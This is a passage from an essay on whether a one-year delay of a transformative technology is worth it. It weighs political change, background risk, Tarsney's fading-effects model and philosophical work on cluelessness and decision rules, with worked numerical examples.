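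Gradual changes in values are usually small over one year. If moral views change mainly as generations replace each other, a year makes little difference, because fewer than 1% of the world's people die in that time. Sudden changes in who holds office matter more. The Forethought essay describes how Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, while her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass. Mary died in November 1558. If a technology for fixing a country's religion forever had arrived in January 1558, England would have been permanently Catholic, but if it had arrived a year later, England would have been permanently Protestant.

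A modern election can have a similar effect. In the invented timetable from the section on choosing the comparison, a one-year delay moves the technology's arrival from ten months before an election to two months after it, so voters choose who will be in charge when it arrives. They may choose someone more careful or, if they are frightened, someone who promises to use the technology against their enemies.

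Laws can take effect within a year as well. Bostrom and colleagues worry about competition over the treatment of artificial minds. If AI workers can suffer, a country that protects them may lose business to one that doesn't. An extra year might be enough to negotiate common standards before most of the economy depends on these workers, but it might also give firms time to organise against those standards. A rushed law could do lasting harm if an AGI enforced it forever, which is a reason to give early rules an expiry date. Forethought's *Better Futures* series proposes explicitly temporary commitments.

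Delay could also let values get worse. MacAskill notes that leaders in several countries have recently entrenched their power. Someone who thinks democracy is in decline would rather have the technology arrive while more of the world is still democratic, but someone who expects concern for animals, foreigners and future generations to keep growing would rather wait. One year of either trend is a small change, but it could be permanent.

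A war or crisis may begin or end during the year of delay. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview published by the AI research institute MIRI, summarises Beckstead's view that a surviving civilisation dominated by conflict and poor decisions could be much less good than one dominated by altruism and wisdom. Governments at war usually give themselves emergency powers and share less with their rivals. If the technology arrives during a war, the victors may make those arrangements permanent.

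Whether to wait then depends on present conditions. Suppose a year that begins in peace has a 5% chance of ending in a major war, and a year that begins in war has a 30% chance of ending in peace. The chance that a war is under way when the technology arrives is as follows (own arithmetic):

| Situation today | Technology arrives in one year | Technology arrives in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 5% | 8% |
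| War | 70% | 51% |

The delay makes a peaceful arrival much more likely during a war and slightly less likely during peacetime. The same applies to anything that varies around a long-run average, such as trust between two governments or the quality of a country's leaders. If conditions are unusually good now, a delayed technology will probably arrive in worse ones, and if they are unusually bad, it will probably arrive in better ones.

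The delay itself may also affect these conditions. Two governments that agree to wait may learn to trust each other's inspectors, and could then agree more easily on how to use the technology. If one government forces the delay on the other by cutting off its chip supply, the technology may arrive during a crisis that the delay caused.

### What a better future is worth

In the running example, the world produces 100 units a year after a good arrival. Now suppose this is an average of two equally likely futures, one producing 105 units a year and the other 95. Both are safe, but they differ by 10 units a year because of who governs and what they value. If a year's delay raises the chance of the better future from 50% to 51%, the expected flow rises by 0.1 units a year. With an 80% chance of a good arrival, the gain over a million years is

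0.8 × 0.01 × 10 × 10^6 = 80,000 units

If a one-year delay raises the chance of the better future by one percentage point, the gain exactly offsets the loss from one more year of background risk at 0.1%, leaving only the net loss of 79 units from a pure delay. If the delay instead lowers that chance by one point, the total loss is about 160,000 units, double the loss from background risk alone (own arithmetic).

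More generally, the improvement offsets the background risk when the change in the chance of the better future, multiplied by the difference between the two futures as a share of the average flow, exceeds the yearly background risk. The chance of a good arrival cancels out. With a background risk of 0.1% and an average flow of 100, the required change is as follows (own arithmetic, ignoring the small loss from the later start):

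| Difference between the two futures, in units a year | Required rise in the chance of the better one, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 |

The answer therefore depends heavily on how widely good futures differ in value. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, one essay in the series argues that the best possible future is a narrow target that humanity would probably have to aim at deliberately, and another argues that humanity may well miss it. If so, the difference could be very large, and even a slight change in the odds would justify waiting a year. MacAskill considers the objection that futures under human control resemble each other much more than they resemble a future run by AI, but he answers that they could still vary dramatically in value. If they differ by only 1%, a year would have to change the odds by 10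 percentage points, which would probably take something as large as a change of government in a leading country.

Safety work can easily outweigh these effects. If the better future is worth 10 units a year more, the delay would have to make it 25 percentage points more likely to match the 2 million units gained by removing a tenth of the arrival risk (own arithmetic). But when safety work has nearly stalled, or the arrival is already very safe, the circumstances of the arrival may matter more than the remaining risk.

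They also matter more if another civilisation would eventually replace ours after human extinction. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If these civilisations would be as good as ours on average, he says, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears. The running example's million years is too short for such a replacement. In a future lasting billions of years, however, the loss from background risk could shrink to a quarter of its size if extinction is the main danger. If the two futures differ in value by 10%, raising the chance of the better one by about a quarter of a percentage point would then offset that loss (own arithmetic).

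For a one-year delay to benefit people now alive, it would have to improve the odds of a better future by more, because some of them would die during the wait. At the actual world death rate, with no discounting and a life expectancy of 1,400 years if the technology arrives and goes well, the delay would have to raise the chance of a future that is 10% better for them by nearly 7 percentage points (own arithmetic).

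All the long-run figures depend on the difference between the two futures lasting the full million years. If reforms removed it after a thousand years, the one-point rise in the chance of the better future would be worth only 80 units, about what the delay loses by starting the future a year late (own arithmetic).

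## Whether long-run effects last and can be foreseen

A difference between two futures rarely ends on a known date. A reform, a war or a religious revival might end it in any century. Suppose there is the same small chance r each year that something wipes the difference out. The chance that it still exists after t years is e^(−rt). If the future is long enough, a difference of D units a year has an expected value of

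∫ D·e^(−rt) dt = D/r

In the running example, a one-point rise in the chance of the better future adds 0.08 units a year in expectation, or 80,000 units if the difference lasts the full million years. With a reversal rate of 1%, it lasts 100 years on average and is worth only 8 units (own arithmetic):

| Chance each year that the difference ends | Value of the improvement, in units |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 |
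| 0.1% | 80 |
| 0.01% | 800 |
| 0.001% | 8,000 |
| 0.0001% | 51,000 |
| None | 80,000 |

At 1%, even a delay that guaranteed the better future when the worse one was otherwise certain would be worth only 800 units, a hundredth of the loss from background risk.

The difference between a good arrangement and a bad one ends if the good one decays or the bad one improves without anyone's help today, so r is the sum of the rates of these two events. If a just constitution would last forever but people living under an unjust one would replace it within about a century, r is still about 1%, and the year of delay makes little long-run difference. A large long-run effect requires both futures to be hard to leave, which is why the mechanisms of lock-in matter.

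### Tarsney's model

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses the same kind of discount to ask whether anyone can predictably improve the far future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years by a tiny amount, ε. The value of the second option is

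ε × ∫ v(t)·e^(−rt) dt

where v(t) is the value of civilisation at time t, counting from a thousand years from now. Here r is the yearly rate of events after which it no longer matters whether civilisation survived those first thousand years. A later catastrophe is one such event, and the rise of a new civilisation in place of an extinct one is another.

To estimate ε, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, which makes ε about 2 × 10^−14. He thinks this estimate is almost certainly far too low, and chooses it to make the test hard.

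In one version of the model, people stay on Earth and v(t) is constant. In the other, they spread to the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so v(t) grows roughly with the cube of time. The next table gives the value of the work on existential risk as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

| Yearly rate, r | People settle the stars | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
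| 0.01% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001% | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001% | 47 million | 0.01 |

With space settlement, the work on existential risk is the better option if r is below about 0.0135% a year, which Tarsney finds plausible but not obvious. Without settlement, r would have to be below about 0.0000012% a year, or roughly one event in 80 million years, which he finds extremely demanding. But this second threshold depends heavily on his pessimistic inputs. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion increase in the chance of survival, and the future Earth produced 100 times as much value as today's, the threshold would be about 0.6% a year.

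Uncertainty about r raises the value of the long-run option. The right procedure is to average the value over the possible rates, which gives low rates much more weight than averaging the rates themselves would. In the running example, suppose there is a 99% chance that the difference between the two futures fades at 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is permanent. The improvement is then worth about 808 units instead of 8, and nearly all of that comes from the chance that the difference is permanent (own arithmetic).

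Tarsney finds the same effect on a larger scale. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the stars, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is then as low as one in a million, the work on existential risk is at least 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. He concludes that if one simply maximises expected value, the case for focusing on the far future withstands the objection that effects fade. But he adds that on some reasonable views, the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, so people who reject fanaticism have grounds to resist it.

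That worry applies much less to a government deciding whether to delay a technology. A delay that changes the chance of a good arrival by a tenth of a percentage point has about 50 billion times the effect of Tarsney's $1 million (own arithmetic). For a single campaigner with little chance of changing the government's mind, the probabilities may again be tiny.

### Which terms of the valuation fade

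Fading reduces some terms of the five-term account much more than others. The added year and the later start hardly fade, because on a calendar count their whole effect falls within the year of delay, and later events cannot cancel it.

Differences in laws, values or who governs are the least likely to last. Tarsney suggests that existential risk may be a better target than social reform because later generations can fairly easily undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if the first attempt fails. The loss of galaxies that move out of reach during a delay is an exception within ΔW, because later generations cannot recover them.

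Later reforms can't undo extinction, but the value of preventing it can still fade. A later catastrophe might have killed the survivors anyway, which the length of the future in W already takes into account. If humanity went extinct, another species or an alien civilisation might also replace it. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that this happens at a rate of no more than one in a million a year. If the replacement were as good as human civilisation, that rate would reduce the loss from background risk from 80,000 units to about 51,000. As with any shortening of the future, the break-even improvement would stay at about 0.08 percentage points (own arithmetic).

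A catastrophe that leaves people alive under a lasting tyranny is harder to classify than extinction. If a revolt could end the tyranny after a few centuries, avoiding it is worth no more than other political improvements of the same size and duration. The tyranny counts as permanent, like extinction, only if the regime can prevent every such revolt.

### Effects that nobody can trace

Even an effect that lasts might do harm instead of good. A delay changes who is born, so the delayed world would eventually have different scientists and tyrants.

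In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to argue against consequentialism. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2024) gives the standard statement of the theory, that a right action is one that has the best consequences. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare lay out one version of the argument. By starting the Holocaust, Hitler changed, on an enormous scale, who was born afterwards. If consequentialism is true, it is therefore almost impossible to tell whether he acted wrongly. But he obviously did, so consequentialism is false.

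Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, rejects the view that effects shrink with time. Stopping to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children they conceive. Everything those children do is then an effect of having stopped. Tarsney's reversal rate doesn't contradict this, because the actual effects of a choice may keep growing while its predictable effects fade.

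Nobody can rely on the good and bad effects to cancel out, either. If a delay has a million independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total will typically be about 800 units from zero (own arithmetic). Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will actually turn out better than another.

Greaves replies to Lenman that a decision depends on expected value. A delay might lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so might launching on time. We have no reason to think a dictator is more likely in one case than the other, so these possibilities don't affect the difference in expected value. She calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

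The answer relies on giving equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence doesn't favour any of them. Lenman rejects this principle, which leads to contradictions if applied without limits. For example, someone who doesn't know a book's colour could give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one in ten, because there are ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unlimited principle. Medical statisticians use a limited form of the principle whenever they begin a trial without favouring any result.

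*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) also holds that Lenman is too pessimistic. It argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the results of a single act. On the other side, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves can't separate the harmless cases from the harmful ones.

### Reasons that don't cancel

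Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects would tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think that they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population may strain resources or produce more inventions. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

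In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) draws a stronger conclusion. Bed nets could slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction, and even a tiny change in that risk could matter more than all the lives the nets save directly. He argues that someone who cares only about the impartial good might therefore have no reason to prefer the malaria charity to one that arranges treats for sick children. He begins to extend the argument to work to prevent extinction, since there is little good evidence that such work succeeds.

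Mogensen admits he can't prove that the evidence is this ambiguous, and rests much of his case on the intuition that it is. He presents the result as a challenge to meet, and doesn't recommend giving to the other charity. Anthony DiGiovanni has since argued that evidence about the future is too poor to show which actions serve the impartial good. In 2026, *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which introduced an online essay contest, said that nobody had yet published a definitive critique.

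### Which case is a one-year delay?

One way to test whether an effect cancels in expectation is to swap the two options in the story and see if it is still as believable. "Because of the delay, two people met and their child became a tyrant" is just as believable with "launch" in place of "delay". Births, chance meetings and the weather all pass this test, so they are cases of simple cluelessness.

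"Because of the delay, engineers found a fatal fault" doesn't pass the test, since engineers are more likely to find a fault if they have longer to look. "Because of the delay, a less careful rival took the lead" doesn't pass either. The first effect favors delay and the second counts against it, and there is no agreed way to compare them. A one-year delay is therefore a complex case, mainly because of Δp and ΔW.

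Suppose some of a government's advisers expect a one-year delay to raise the chance of a good arrival by 2 percentage points and the chance of the better future by 1 point. Others expect the delay to benefit a careless rival, lowering those chances by 0.5 points and 1 point respectively. After subtracting the losses from background risk and the later start, the optimists value the delay at about +2 million units and the pessimists at about −660,000 (own arithmetic).

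If political differences fade at 1% a year and the danger at arrival is extinction, the advisers' estimates become about +1.9 million and −580,000. The signs still differ because the advisers disagree about safety.

### Settling on a best guess

The government could give each group a weight and choose the option with the higher expected value. With equal weights, the delay is worth about 670,000 units and the government should wait, but it should launch if the optimists get less than about 25% of the weight (own arithmetic). Moving their weight from 26% to 24% would reverse the decision, and there may be no evidence that could justify one figure over the other.

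Greaves allows that this may be the right response. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Mogensen calls it naive because he thinks such deep uncertainty can't reasonably be reduced to one precise figure. But the response matches how people make other hard decisions. Greaves observes that going to war, raising taxes and choosing a career involve similar conflicts between reasons, and that most people decide without feeling paralysed. This suggests that conflicting reasons alone don't make a decision impossible, though it doesn't show that the weights people choose are good ones.

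### Using a range of probabilities

Someone who thinks the evidence doesn't support a single weight can keep a set of probability estimates. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen considers plausible, they prefer the delay only if it has a higher expected value under every estimate in the set. The government's range runs from −660,000 to +2 million units, so the rule permits both waiting and launching.

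If the two options were tied, a small bonus for one would decide between them. Here, even an extra 100,000 units for launching would leave a range from −760,000 to +1.9 million, so the rule would still permit either choice. Evidence can settle the choice if it convinces the pessimists that the delay would raise the chance of a good arrival by more than about 0.16 percentage points. Every estimate would then favour waiting, even if the pessimists still expected worse politics (own arithmetic).

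A drawback of the rule is that a series of permissible choices can lead to a needless loss. Mogensen describes two bets, adapted from the philosopher Adam Elga. The first pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but the rule permits someone whose probability for the claim ranges from below 40% to above 60% to refuse each bet in turn. Similarly, it would permit the government to pay 50 units to stop the project and another 50 to restart it the next day. The government would end up with nearly the original launch date and 100 fewer units (own arithmetic).

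Another rule gives a clearer answer by comparing the worst expected value of each option. Launching now is worth 80 million units if everyone accepts the 80% chance of success, while waiting could be worth as little as 79.3 million, so launching is better under this rule. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. Greaves also considers a rule on which neither option is permissible, and a second on which there is no fact about whether either is permissible. She thinks the second best captures the discomfort people feel in these cases, but it leaves the government without advice.

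### Setting aside what nobody can assess

Many people are inclined to act on the effects they can judge and ignore the rest. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) turn this into a theory with two versions. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out each beneficiary for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. Top-down bracketing chooses what is best for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is clear.

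In the running example, the bottom-up calculation leaves out future people because the advisers disagree about whether the delay would help them. It also leaves out most living people, because they gain from the delay on the optimists' estimates and lose on the pessimists'. The exceptions are people with more than about a 2.5% chance of dying during the year, mostly the old and seriously ill. Assuming a successful launch would give them 1,400 more years, they lose from the delay on both estimates, so launching now is the right choice under the theory (own arithmetic).

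That result gives the decision to a small minority, even though the delay might improve the odds of survival for everyone else. It also shows that ignoring the far future doesn't remove all cluelessness, since the same dispute about safety affects people alive today.

Top-down bracketing also recommends launching, because some groups of living people lose on both estimates and none gains on both. But if the pessimists changed their estimate of the delay's effect on the chance of a good arrival from −0.5 to +0.2 percentage points, the delay would be better on every estimate for present and future people taken together. The largest group with the same result on every estimate would then be everyone, and the recommendation would switch to waiting (own arithmetic). A modest change in one estimate can therefore bring the long-run future back into the decision.

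Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that both versions can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. They argue that a natural extension to series of choices stops anyone from exploiting these circular rankings to make a person worse off step by step. Bottom-up bracketing can also reject an option that does better however events turn out. They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term. *Impartial Partially* (2026) reports that DiGiovanni, one of the theory's authors, had earlier expressed sympathy for this kind of response in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* but also raised doubts about it.

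### Keeping later choices open

Another response is to prefer whatever leaves more choices for later. This seems to favour waiting, because nobody can undo a launch and a delay has option value if people learn something useful in the meantime.

Suppose a month of study would show which group of advisers is right. The month would lose about 6,700 units through background risk and lost benefits. With equal weights on the two groups, studying first and then waiting the year only if the optimists are right is worth about 990,000 units, compared with 670,000 for committing to the year's wait immediately. For someone using a range, studying first reduces the possible loss from 660,000 units to 6,700. The maximality rule still permits launching at once, because studying first would be slightly worse if the pessimists were right (own arithmetic). To rule out launching at once, a government would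 have to add some preference for reversible steps that risk little.

Waiting closes off some choices. People who die during the year lose theirs, and a temporary halt may become permanent. In the running example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a permanent halt means an expected loss of about 80,000 units, as much as from a year of background risk (own arithmetic). Later decision-makers may also choose badly. If a careless government is likely to take office next year, leaving the decision to it could be worse than deciding now, and predicting what that government would do is a case of complex cluelessness.
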